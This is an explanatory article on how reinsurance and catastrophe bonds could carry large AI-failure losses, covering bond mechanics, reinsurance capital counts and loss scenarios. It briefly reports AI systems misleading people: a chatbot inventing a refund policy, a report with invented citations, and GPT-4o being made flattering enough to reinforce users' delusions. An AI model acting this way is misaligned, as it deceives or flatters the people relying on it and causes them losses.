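# Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds for AI catastrophe losses

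## How reinsurance and catastrophe bonds carry large losses

Reinsurance is insurance that insurance companies buy to pass on part of their own losses. Catastrophe bonds pass losses to investors, such as pension funds and hedge funds, who earn a fairly high yearly return but lose some or all of their principal (the money they put in) if a defined disaster happens. These bonds are the best-known insurance-linked securities (ILS), investments whose return depends on insured losses. Most of these bonds cover storms and earthquakes, and investors had $65.5 billion at risk in them in mid-2026, according to *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (Medina and Wei, 2026).

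Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds could both carry AI catastrophe losses, which are very large losses from the failure or misuse of AI systems, insured or not. No one appears to have issued a catastrophe bond on losses from AI behaviour yet, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on how the two tools work for hurricanes, on bonds covering other man-made risks such as cyberattacks, and on pricing theory.

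### Why one shared event is worse than thousands of separate ones

Consider a hypothetical insurer that sells 20,000 policies to businesses. Each policy pays $100,000 if the business's AI software fails badly, and each has a 2% chance of a claim in any year. If claims are independent, meaning that a claim from one business doesn't change the chance of a claim from another, the insurer should expect 400 claims a year, or $40 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is about 20 claims, or $2 million. Premiums of $40 million and another $6 million of capital would therefore cover the claims in nearly every year.

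If all 20,000 businesses instead use the same AI model, the 2% becomes the chance that the model fails for all of them in a given year. Claims still average $40 million a year, but they all come at once, in about one year out of 50, and the $2 billion total bankrupts the insurer.

Much weaker correlation than this can still make an insurer's total claims far less predictable. If the loss on each policy has standard deviation σ, and the losses on any two policies have correlation ρ, then the average loss across n policies has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As the insurer sells more policies, this shrinks towards σ√ρ, which is zero only when ρ is zero. With ρ at only 0.05, the standard deviation of the invented insurer's total claims is about $63 million instead of $2 million.

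Jaffee, in *Commentary*, credits the economist David Cummins with the same point about capital: as the number of policies grows, the amount an insurer needs per policy approaches zero if the risks are independent, but not if they are correlated. Jaffee adds that some losses have fat tails, which means that extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a bell curve. An insurer that replaces one such risk with half shares in two of them may end up with more total risk.

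Accumulation risk is the danger that one event will cause claims on many policies, and insurers often raise it when they discuss AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not a thousand or more claims at once. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the firm, a reinsurance broker, expects that flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries and countries at the same time.

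### From the policyholder to the investor

The hypothetical insurer cannot keep $2 billion idle in case of one bad year, so it buys reinsurance. The Chicago Fed's *Do Insurers in Catastrophe-Prone Regions Buy Enough Reinsurance?* (2016) divides reinsurance contracts into proportional and non-proportional. Under a proportional contract, the reinsurer repays a fixed share of the insurer's losses. Catastrophe cover is usually non-proportional, which means the reinsurer pays only for the part of a loss that falls between a lower limit (the attachment point) and an upper limit (the exhaustion point). The range between these limits is called a layer.

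Suppose an insurer bears the first $100 million of losses from any event. Reinsurers cover losses from $100 million to $1.0 billion, and a catastrophe bond covers those from $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. The insurer bears anything above that. Then the AI model fails for a little over half of the policyholders, and 11,000 of them claim a total of $1.1 billion. The insurer pays them all, recovers $900 million from its reinsurers and $100 million from the bond, and bears the remaining $100 million itself.

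The reinsurers may not bear the whole $900 million either, because they buy reinsurance of their own, called retrocession. A reinsurer that took a third of the layer and bought retrocession for losses above $200 million would pay $200 million of its $300 million share, and another company would pay the remaining $100 million. Reinsurers also get cover directly from investors. *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) describes a December 2020 bond that covered the reinsurer Swiss Re against US storms. Swiss Re wanted at least $150 million of cover and got $300 million because so many investors wanted to buy the bond. Money that outside investors put directly behind reinsurance risk is called alternative capital.

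Reinsurers turn to outside investors because their own capital is limited. Cummins and Trainar (2009) argue in *Securitization, Insurance, and Reinsurance* that reinsurance works efficiently for fairly small, uncorrelated risks but can become uneconomic as losses grow larger and more correlated. A loss large enough to use up much of the reinsurance industry's capital would be small relative to the world's stock and bond markets.

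The catastrophe bond market grew out of a shortage of reinsurance for coastal property after Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992 and caused $15.5 billion of insured losses. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) reports that eight insurers failed as a result, while the Grantham Research Institute's *What role do catastrophe bonds play in managing the physical risks* (2024) reports 11. The first catastrophe bonds appeared in the mid-1990s.

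### A catastrophe bond, step by step

The invented insurer is the sponsor of a three-year, $200 million bond, which means it buys the protection. It first sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only for this deal and whose assets the sponsor's creditors can't reach if the sponsor goes bankrupt. The SPV signs a reinsurance contract with the sponsor and sells $200 million of bonds to investors. It puts the proceeds into a trust account as collateral for any payout and invests them in something very safe, such as a fund of short-term US government debt.

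Each year the sponsor pays investors a spread of 8% of the principal, or $16 million, and the collateral earns them another 4%, or $8 million. Their total return is $24 million, or 12%. The 4% is not guaranteed, because most catastrophe bonds pay a floating rate that follows the return on money market funds (CFA Institute, 2025), but the sponsor's $16 million stays the same.

To judge whether 12% is enough, investors need the expected loss, which is the average share of principal lost per year. A specialist modelling firm estimates it by calculating the chance that a loss exceeds each point in the layer within a year, then averaging those chances. If the chance falls evenly from 2.5% at $1.0 billion to 1.5% at $1.2 billion, the expected loss is 2%, or $4 million a year.

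The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, here 8% over 2%, or 4. The sponsor therefore pays four dollars for every dollar it expects to recover. Investors earn 12% in most years and, rarely, lose a great deal. Their expected return after losses is 10% a year, six points more than the collateral alone would earn.

If no event causes a loss of $1.0 billion or more within the three years, the SPV returns the $200 million to investors and closes. If one does, investors lose a share of principal equal to (loss − $1.0 billion) ÷ $200 million, up to all of it, so a loss of $1.1 billion takes half. The table shows the payments over the three years, assuming that any payout happens at the end of the second year and that the third year's payments fall in proportion to the remaining principal.

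| Loss from the event | Sponsor pays in spread | Sponsor receives | Investors' yearly payments, in total | Principal returned | Investors' overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.0 billion | $48m | $0 | $72m | $200m | gain of $72m |
| $1.1 billion | $40m | $100m | $60m | $100m | loss of $40m |
| $1.2 billion or more | $32m | $200m | $48m | $0 | loss of $152m |

Some bonds have a binary payout instead, in which investors lose a fixed amount, usually everything, as soon as the loss reaches the attachment point. On such a bond, a loss of $999 million would cost investors nothing, but a loss of $1,000 million would cost them $200 million, which creates an obvious incentive to dispute the last million. Medina and Wei prove that the sliding scale is the best design for a sponsor that wants to avoid large net losses, provided that the payout never rises faster than the loss. They impose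 this condition, which rules out binary payouts from the start, because of moral hazard, since a sponsor should not be able to gain by making its own loss bigger.

Reinsurance contracts usually include a reinstatement, which refills the cover after an event in return for an extra premium. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) notes that catastrophe bonds usually have none, so a $1.2 billion event in the first year would leave the invented insurer with no cover in that layer for the other two years. The Academy thinks this matters less than it seems, because two such extreme events in the same period are very unlikely. That is reasonable for hurricanes but less clear for a software fault, where the same weakness could cause another loss before anyone fixes it.

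### Triggers and basis risk

The trigger is the contract term that determines whether investors lose principal, and how much. There are four common types:

- An indemnity trigger uses the sponsor's own loss, as in the invented bond.
- An industry loss trigger uses an index of what the event cost the whole insurance industry.
- A parametric trigger uses a measurement of the event itself, such as wind speed or hours of outage.
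- A modelled loss trigger uses the loss that an agreed computer model calculates from the details of the event.

Any trigger other than an indemnity trigger exposes the sponsor to significant basis risk, the risk that the payout does not match its loss. If the invented bond paid out after a set number of hours of outage, and the AI model stayed online but gave wrong answers, the insurer could lose $1.1 billion and collect nothing. Indemnity triggers keep this risk low, but investors must then rely on loss reports from the sponsor, which receives the payout. Ery and Koch (2026), in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond*, treat this as a trade-off between basis risk and moral hazard in every bond.

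A catastrophe bond's payout can depend heavily on how losses are calculated. In 2010 the US insurer American Family sponsored a $100 million bond, through an SPV named Mariah Re, that covered industry losses from thunderstorms and tornadoes above $825 million. The next spring's tornado season was the costliest the country had seen. According to the Chicago Fed, the modelling firm AIR Worldwide had put the industry's losses at $836.6 million by 31 October 2011, so investors would lose $11.6 million. Four weeks later AIR changed its label for one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". Its method gave metropolitan losses more weight, so the estimate rose to $954.6 million and investors lost the entire $100 million.

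### What full collateral buys, and what it costs

A reinsurer pays claims out of its general funds, so a disaster large enough to trigger the contract may also bankrupt the reinsurer. In the hypothetical bond, the $200 million is in the trust account from the first day, so payment to the sponsor does not depend on the investors, or anyone else, being solvent when the loss occurs.

A catastrophe bond works only as long as its collateral is safe. Before 2008, bonds often relied on an investment bank to guarantee the value of the collateral through a swap, a contract to exchange one stream of returns for another. Lehman Brothers was the guarantor for four catastrophe bonds when it collapsed in September 2008. Investors realised that they had been carrying the risk of a bank failure as well as the risk of a hurricane, and sponsors issued no new bonds until early 2009. Since then, the usual collateral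 has been a money market fund that holds US Treasury debt.

This kind of safety is expensive because investors have to lock up a dollar for every dollar of cover, and the sponsor pays the spread on all of it. The money can also stay locked up after the cover has ended. In the Academy's example, a hurricane strikes in the third year of a three-year bond, and the claims take years to settle. The investors' $120 million stays in the trust account for two more years, with the sponsor still paying for it, until an outside actuary certifies the final loss and each side gets $60 million.

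A reinsurer can provide the same cover as catastrophe bonds with less capital. Suppose it sells ten contracts like the invented bond, each covering $200 million. For simplicity, suppose each has a 2% yearly chance of a total loss and no chance of a partial one. If the ten risks are independent, three or more will cause losses in the same year less than once in a thousand years. Capital of $400 million, enough for two full payouts, is therefore nearly always sufficient. Ten catastrophe bonds giving the same cover would need $2 billion.

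That saving depends on the risks being independent. If a single failure triggers all ten contracts, the reinsurer owes $2 billion and its $400 million pays only a fifth of the claims. Braun and Kousky observe that in the highest layers of catastrophe cover the benefit of diversification becomes negligible, and reinsurers too have to hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of exposure. Their shareholders often want a higher return on that capital than bond investors do, so the bond can then be cheaper. The same would probably apply to cover against the failure of one widely used AI model, because ten insurers in ten countries could all have customers who rely on it.

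## Measuring the capital that could be available

If cover against the failure of a widely used AI model needs close to a dollar of capital for each dollar of exposure, the amount of capital in the market limits how much cover anyone can buy. That capital reached a record in 2026 by all three main published counts. But the counts differ by around $100 billion, and none measures how much reinsurers and investors would commit to a new kind of risk.

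### Three counts of one industry

The broker Aon gives the highest figure for global reinsurer capital, $800 billion on 30 June 2026, up $15 billion in six months (Wells 2026, *Aon sees 'more flexible' reinsurance market in 2027 as capital hits $800bn*). Of this, $144.5 billion was alternative capital (Jimenez-Sanchez 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026) puts the total for the same date at $688 billion, but alternative capital slightly higher, at $147 billion. The insurance rating agency AM Best and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expect $705 billion by the end of 2026, including $130 billion from outside investors (Mixides 2026, *Dedicated reinsurance capital expected to hit record $705bn in 2026*).

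Their disagreements are easier to see at the end of 2025, a date that all three cover. Aon's figures here come from its *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) and Gallagher Re's from the full-year edition of its *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026).

| Count, end of 2025 | Traditional capital | Alternative capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | $649bn | $136bn | $785bn |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter | $540bn | $123bn | $663bn |
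| Gallagher Re | $513bn | $135bn | $648bn |

The three nearly agree on alternative capital, so most of the gap is in traditional capital, the reinsurers' own money. Aon adds up the equity that reinsurers report in their accounts, which also backs the insurance many of them sell directly to businesses and households. The other two estimate "dedicated" capital, the part that supports reinsurance. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) describes Aon's as the wider measure and warns against comparing it directly with Gallagher Re's.

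Estimates of reinsurance capital seem to depend heavily on what is counted. Gallagher Re put the total at $768 billion for the end of 2024 (Gallin, 2025, *Global reinsurance capital rises to new high of $805bn*). A year later the firm published a total of $648 billion and called it an 11% increase, which implies about $584 billion for the end of 2024. The two figures for the same date differ by $184 billion, so the firm must have changed what it counts.

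Aon's total also combines two different measures. It counts traditional capital as equity (what a company owns minus what it owes) and alternative capital as limit (the most investors could have to pay on contracts they have already signed). Gallagher Re leaves life, health and mortgage risks out of its alternative capital, which makes its figures the better starting point for AI cover.

### The catastrophe bond market

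Catastrophe bonds are one part of alternative capital, so adding their total to the figures above would count them twice. The rest includes sidecars, through which investors take a share of a reinsurer's business, and private reinsurance contracts backed by full collateral.

The trade publication Artemis keeps the most widely used count of catastrophe bonds. Its *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in 2025* (2026) reports just over $61.3 billion outstanding at the end of 2025, 24% more than a year earlier. The total had reached $67.6 billion by late November 2026, with $22 billion issued since January, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* (2026). The fund manager SCOR Investment Partners expects the total to pass $70 billion soon, Willard (2026) reports in *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*.

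Very little of this money covers anything but natural disasters. Sponsors issued $25.6 billion in 2025, of which just over $1.1 billion was for other perils, such as cyberattacks and terrorism, up from $675 million in 2024. Artemis also counts $60.7 billion of bonds outstanding under Rule 144A, the US rule that lets issuers sell to large institutions without a public offering. Almost $57 billion of those cover property catastrophes, which leaves roughly $3.7 billion, or 6%, for everything else.

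The share has not grown steadily either. Sponsors issued $11.3 billion of bonds in the second quarter of 2026, the market's busiest quarter so far, but Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) found none that covered risks other than catastrophes. Bonds on US disasters alone made up 81% of the quarter's issuance.

### Why capital is not capacity

Capacity is the amount of cover that reinsurers and investors are willing to sell against a particular risk. It is much smaller than capital because most capital already backs other commitments. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) estimates that natural disasters will cost insurers an average of $171 billion a year in property losses. Reinsurers pay part of that, as well as claims from lawsuits, shipping, aviation and many other risks.

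Reinsurers also need a buffer of capital. Regulators set a minimum, and rating agencies expect more before they award a high rating. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) covers 20 large reinsurers, which at the end of 2025 held 11% more capital than S&P's strictest test requires, a test set at a 99.99% confidence level. If the same were true of all $541 billion of traditional capital in Gallagher Re's mid-2026 count, the surplus would be about $54 billion.

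AM Best's method gives a larger figure. Traditional reinsurers were using 77% of their capital at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier, according to Asia Insurance Review's *Reinsurance capital to hit new record US$705bn later this year* (2026). The unused 23% of $540 billion would be about $124 billion. The two agencies measure different things, so $54 billion to $124 billion is only a rough range for free traditional capital.

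AI cover would have to compete for that money. AM Best notes that reinsurers can use spare capital to buy other companies, expand in other kinds of insurance or pay their shareholders. S&P's 20 reinsurers returned more than $20 billion to shareholders in 2025, out of net income of more than $50 billion.

### What one disaster may cost a reinsurer

Reinsurers limit how much they could lose to any one kind of disaster. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* compares each company's capital with what it would lose to natural catastrophes in a year bad enough to be expected only once in 250 years. For 2026, that loss averages 21% of capital, almost the same as in 2025, although it varies widely between companies.

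Twenty-one percent of the $541 billion of traditional capital is about $114 billion. Reinsurers are prepared to lose that much in an extreme year on all the world's hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wildfires combined. These are the risks they know best, and they have long records and detailed computer models for them. They are unlikely to put nearly as much capital behind AI failures, for which they have neither.

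The 21% is also a net figure. The reinsurers in S&P's group pass on about half their exposure to these extreme events through retrocession and other deals. If nobody would sell retrocession for AI losses, a reinsurer could sell only about half as much AI cover for the same net exposure.

S&P believes that reinsurers could withstand industry-wide insured losses of more than $300 billion and still pass its strictest test. It assumes that, over the long term, the reinsurers in its group bear about 20% of insured catastrophe losses, which would be $60 billion of a $300 billion loss, while other insurers and investors bear the rest. S&P forecasts that the group will make $51 billion before tax in 2026 after setting aside $21.5 billion for catastrophes. The group could therefore pay nearly $73 billion of catastrophe claims that year before starting to use up capital.

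Insurers and reinsurers might split an AI loss differently. Reinsurers' share of hurricane losses is low partly because primary insurers keep the first layer of each loss. If one AI failure led to thousands of claims that far exceeded that layer, as in the hypothetical case of the insurer with 20,000 policies, reinsurers could bear most of the total. A $300 billion AI loss could then cost them much more than a $300 billion hurricane.

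Existing contracts tie up alternative capital as collateral, so covering a new peril requires either new investors or money from maturing bonds. Aon counted $10.4 billion of catastrophe bonds maturing in the first half of 2026, while sponsors issued $17.1 billion of new ones. An AI bond would have to compete for the money from maturing bonds with sponsors offering familiar hurricane risk.

### How the market recovered from bad years

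Total capital has held up well through years of heavy catastrophe losses. Aon's estimate rose from $595 billion to $605 billion in 2017, even though Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck that year. It fell to $585 billion in 2018, then rose to $625 billion in 2019.

Aon's count had its worst fall of the past decade in 2022, from $675 billion to $575 billion. Hurricane Ian hit Florida that year, but the larger cause was a rise in interest rates, which reduced the market value of the bonds that reinsurers own. Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* for 2022 puts the fall at 12%, to $638 billion, on an accounting basis, but calls that figure open to misinterpretation because solvency on an economic basis generally improved. Higher interest rates also reduce the present value of future claims, which the accounts did not fully reflect. Aon's count was back to $670 billion by the end of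 2023.

Buyers had a harder time than those totals suggest. Reinsurers raised prices sharply at the start of 2023. They also raised attachment points, so primary insurers had to bear more of each loss. Attachment points have mostly stayed high, and in 2025 S&P's group paid 13.5% of insured catastrophe losses, well below the 20% S&P assumes for the long term. Outside investors were also slow to add money after 2017. Aon's figure for alternative capital was $97 billion in 2018 and $93 billion in 2022, and it started to grow quickly only after prices had risen.

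This record is encouraging for AI cover, but it doesn't include a catastrophe that destroyed a large part of the industry's capital. Reinsurers also had good reason to keep selling hurricane cover after a bad season, because one bad season is a poor predictor of the next. After a large AI failure, they might reasonably fear that other models had the same weakness, and wait to sell more cover until someone had found the cause.

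### An illustration of what a new peril could draw

No reinsurer or investor appears to have published a limit for AI catastrophe losses across the market, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations. They assume a dollar of capital for each dollar of cover.

| Pool in 2026 | Size | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional capital, June | $541bn | $5.4bn | $27bn | $54bn |
| Alternative capital, June | $147bn | $1.5bn | $7.4bn | $15bn |
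| Both together | $688bn | $6.9bn | $34bn | $69bn |
| Catastrophe bonds alone, November | $67.6bn | $0.7bn | $3.4bn | $6.8bn |

Alternative capital already includes the last row. Using Aon's total of $800 billion instead of Gallagher Re's would raise the 1% figure for both pools from $6.9 billion to $8 billion. The result depends far more on the percentage chosen than on which total is used.

Ten per cent looks unattainable for a new risk. Traditional reinsurers would have to commit $54 billion, nearly half of what they would put at risk from all natural catastrophes on the estimate above. That would also use up the whole surplus implied by S&P's test.

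Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, because one attack or software flaw can also hit many policyholders at once. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades. The largest cyber bond by the end of 2025 was a $300 million deal for the insurer Beazley, according to Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). That was about 0.5% of the catastrophe bond market. Today, 5% of the market would be $3.4 billion, nearly as much as the $3.7 billion outstanding on cyber, terrorism and all other non-property risks at the end of 2025.

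The comparison is harder for traditional capital because none of the three counts shows how much of it backs cyber cover. S&P expects reinsurers to remain the main bearers of accumulation risk from cyberattacks. It also names cyber as one of the areas with an especially wide gap between total and insured losses. Two decades of growth have evidently not produced enough cover to close that gap.

For bonds, the evidence supports at most 1% in the first few years. Even that, at about $700 million, would be more than twice the size of Beazley's record deal. For traditional capital, 1% is more of a guess, but it seems achievable because it would put only about a twentieth as much at risk as natural catastrophes do. On these assumptions, AI cover might start with about $5 billion to $7 billion from the whole market. Reaching 5% would probably take many years and a good deal of loss data.

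Some of that might not be new money. An attacker could use an AI system to break into thousands of companies, and insurers might then receive claims under both cyber and AI policies. A careful reinsurer would count both kinds of cover towards the same limit, so each dollar of AI cover could reduce the amount of cyber cover it can sell.

### Whether falling prices make reinsurers readier for new risks

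The insurance industry calls a market soft when cover is plentiful and prices are falling, and 2026 has been a very soft year. In January, Gallagher Re's index of property catastrophe prices fell by 15%, and similar indices from Howden Re and Guy Carpenter fell by 14.7% and 12% (Dyson, 2026). Aon found that prices for US catastrophe cover fell a further 15% to 25% in the middle of the year. But prices are still well above those of 2017, during the previous soft market, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026).

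Catastrophe bonds have become cheaper for sponsors too. The average ratio of spread to expected loss on new bonds fell from 3.68 in the last quarter of 2023 to 2.44 in the last quarter of 2025. For a bond with an expected loss of 2%, that would cut the yearly spread from about 7.4% to 4.9%.

The main cause is that capital has grown faster than demand. Gallagher Re estimates that the supply of capital rose by 5% in the first half of 2026 while demand slipped by 0.2%, using reinsurers' revenue growth as a stand-in for demand (Insurance Business, *Reinsurers post near-record returns, but the numbers have a catch*). Low losses have added to the surplus. Natural catastrophes cost insurers $91 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the lowest since 2019 (Willard, 2026, *Global insured natural catastrophe losses reach $91bn in 9M'26, lowest since 2019*). Gallagher Re thinks the industry could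 take another $50 billion to $75 billion event on top of normal losses in the second half of the year and still earn the return its shareholders require (Artemis, 2026, *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn*).

Falling returns on Florida hurricane risk should in theory help a sponsor with an unusual risk, because they give investors more reason to study a bond that pays better and doesn't depend on the weather. There is some evidence of this. S&P sees growing investor interest in cyber, wildfire and casualty risks (casualty insurance mainly covers legal liability), and Gallagher Re has found alternative capital moving into casualty. In early 2026 a sponsor brought to market a deal that Artemis (2026) lists as covering cloud outages, which are fairly close to an AI failure.

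But reinsurers have mostly used their freedom to offer more of what they already sell. Aon found that at the mid-year renewals they were more willing to cover wildfires, add cover at the top of existing programmes and pay for the combined losses from several smaller disasters. Several companies responded to falling prices by lowering the maximum share they would take of any one contract. S&P expects reinsurers to be less willing to take on catastrophe risk in 2027 because the premiums will pay them less for bearing it.

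The soft market makes 2026 a good time to seek AI cover, but it is weak evidence that anyone will supply much of it. One severe hurricane season could push prices up again and leave reinsurers with little interest in unfamiliar risks, even if no AI system had caused a loss. A sponsor that found willing investors would therefore have a reason to choose a three-year bond over reinsurance that renews every year.

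## Estimating AI catastrophe losses and comparing them with the capital

AI cover that starts at $5 billion to $7 billion could be ample by one measure of a disaster's losses and trivial by another. Published loss estimates range from millions of dollars to trillions, partly because they describe different events and partly because they count different kinds of loss. Few of the largest estimates come from models of AI.

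### Three losses from one event

The economic loss is everything an event costs, whoever bears it. It includes direct costs, such as repairs and lost sales, and some estimates also count the wider fall in a country's output. The legally recoverable loss is the part that victims can make someone else pay through a contract or the courts. The insured loss is the part that insurers owe under their policies, and only this part reaches reinsurers and catastrophe bond investors.

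Insured losses can be much smaller than total economic losses. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It caused an estimated $15 billion in damage, most of it uninsured, according to Digital Watch's summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers only the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and estimates that cyber insurers would pay 10% to 20% of them. The cyber risk modeling firm CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion, about 3% to 10% of the $15 billion.

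CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage could be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* reported that industry sources considered the effect on insurers' finances negligible. Most cyber policies start to pay only after about eight hours of disruption. Many large companies also bear the first part of any loss (the retention), and their policy limits were low compared with what an outage can cost.

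The legally recoverable loss may be smaller still. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over more than $500 million of losses, but CrowdStrike's lawyers say the contract caps damages in the single-digit millions, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. If they are right, Delta can recover less than 2% of that. A judge let parts of the case go ahead in May 2025, and lawyers told TechTarget that proof of gross negligence could override the cap. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court had dismissed delayed passengers' claims because US airline law overrides the state laws the passengers relied on.

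The ratio of recoverable to insured losses is not fixed. Delta's insurer might pay for lost revenue even if Delta had no claim against CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike's liability insurer might not have to pay unless Delta won its case.

Insured losses from AI are especially hard to count because most of the cover is silent, meaning the policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports a large insurer's concern that confirmed AI claims understate the exposure, because other losses fall under cyber, liability and company directors' policies.

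### How to build a scenario estimate

To estimate losses from a scenario, analysts choose an event, then estimate how many systems it would affect, for how long, what each affected unit would lose and how much of that insurers would owe. For the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix estimated a total loss of $5.4 billion and an average of $44 million per company. Dividing the total by the average gives about 123 companies, so the average probably covers only those that the outage affected. The loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. But healthcare had the largest total, at $1.94 billion against $0.86 billion for air travel, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

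The same method works for an AI outage, although these inputs are invented. Suppose 200,000 businesses depend on one provider's models. Half switch to a backup, and the other 100,000 each lose $5,000 an hour. The provider's contracts cap its liability at $20,000 per customer. Of the affected businesses, 40% have insurance for such outages, with an eight-hour waiting period, a $50,000 retention and a $1 million limit.

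| Length of outage | Economic loss | Recoverable from the provider | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $3bn | $2bn | $0 |
| 48 hours | $24bn | $2bn | $6bn |
| 14 days | $168bn | $2bn | $40bn |

In the 48-hour outage, each insured business can claim for 40 hours, or $200,000. It bears $50,000 of that and receives $150,000, so 40,000 claims total $6 billion. In the 14-day outage, the $1 million limit applies. Without it, insurers would owe nearly $64 billion.

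The estimates are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the backups ran on the same cloud service as the failed models, every figure in the table except the zero would double. But a constant hourly loss is probably too pessimistic for a long outage, since many businesses would find another provider within days. The 40% may also be too high. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control this risk by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping limits on AI policies in the tens of millions of dollars.

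### CyberCube's six families of AI events

Estimating losses requires first choosing which events to estimate. The most detailed list is in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, who work at CyberCube. They started with the firm's existing description of a cyber catastrophe, which has four parts: an attacker, a method, a single point of failure (a technology on which many companies depend) and an impact. They then asked how AI would change each part.

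AI as a method mostly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and AI as a single point of failure looks much like a cloud service that can break down. Both fit reasonably well within cyber insurance. But an AI agent can also cause harm with no attacker involved and with nothing broken, for example by giving false information while working as designed. Laux and colleagues therefore built a broader framework, which they call I2T2, around four ways in which AI creates insurance risk: information, intelligence, tactics and the technology stack. Six event families follow from it:

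- **Media, regulatory and protected information:** the way a company builds or trains an AI system breaks the law. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books is an example.
- **Output generation failure:** an AI system produces bad information and a person acts on it. Deloitte refunded part of the price of a A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained invented citations.
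- **Automated decision failure:** an AI system itself takes a harmful action or decision. Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had made up.
- **AI physical perils:** a bad decision causes injury or property damage, whether by accident or because someone instructed the system to do harm. This family includes the design of biological agents.
- **Adversarial exploitation:** criminals use AI against people or computers. Scammers took about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup with a video call full of deepfaked colleagues.
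- **Supply chain and dependency failure:** a model, or something it runs on, fails or becomes unavailable to everyone who uses it.

The second, third and fourth families reflect how much authority people have given the system, from supplying information to acting in the physical world. The families give insurers a useful checklist for finding which policies might have to pay. They are not yet a loss model, because Laux and colleagues give no probabilities or loss totals and derived the families from the firm's own analysis rather than from claims data. They explain that totals are hard to produce because an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not easily what it uses Claude for, and the cost of an hour's outage depends mostly on the use.

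### Failure of a shared model provider

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments of the large models on which businesses build their AI tools, according to Trout and colleagues. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this concentration the only truly new insurance problem among the 55 AI threats they studied. They point out that the failure of a widely used model could cause losses for many customers at once, that the maximum loss has no clear limit because the number of customers keeps growing, and that buyers would not pay a premium that reflected the worst case. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions they surveyed covers the combined losses of many insurers from such a failure.

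A provider can fail its customers in several ways. Its service can go down, as in the hypothetical outage. It can also lose permission to operate. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and the model did not return until 1 July. Few businesses had probably come to depend on it in three days, but the withdrawal of an established model could be very costly. Finally, a model can stay online but behave badly. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the change within a week because the model had started to reinforce some users' delusions.

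There are good reasons to doubt the worst versions of this scenario. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. Specialists from Guy Carpenter argued at a conference covered in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modellers. However, they expected it to make cyber events more frequent and severe.

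Recent outages support the sceptics, at least for insured losses. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports that an outage in late 2026 probably cost cyber insurers between $100 million and $1 billion. But outages are obvious, and companies start to fix them at once. A fault that made a model give subtly wrong medical or engineering advice could go unnoticed for months, and an eight-hour waiting period would do little to limit those claims. No one appears to have published a loss estimate for such a fault, so any total would be a guess.

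### Cyberattacks and mass injury claims

There are better estimates of losses from cyberattacks. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system. They estimated that it would cost the world $3.5 trillion in output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, whose costs range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

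The probabilities are less clear than the loss estimates. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance within five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance in five years. It is therefore unclear whether the published expected loss of $140 billion covers five years or one.

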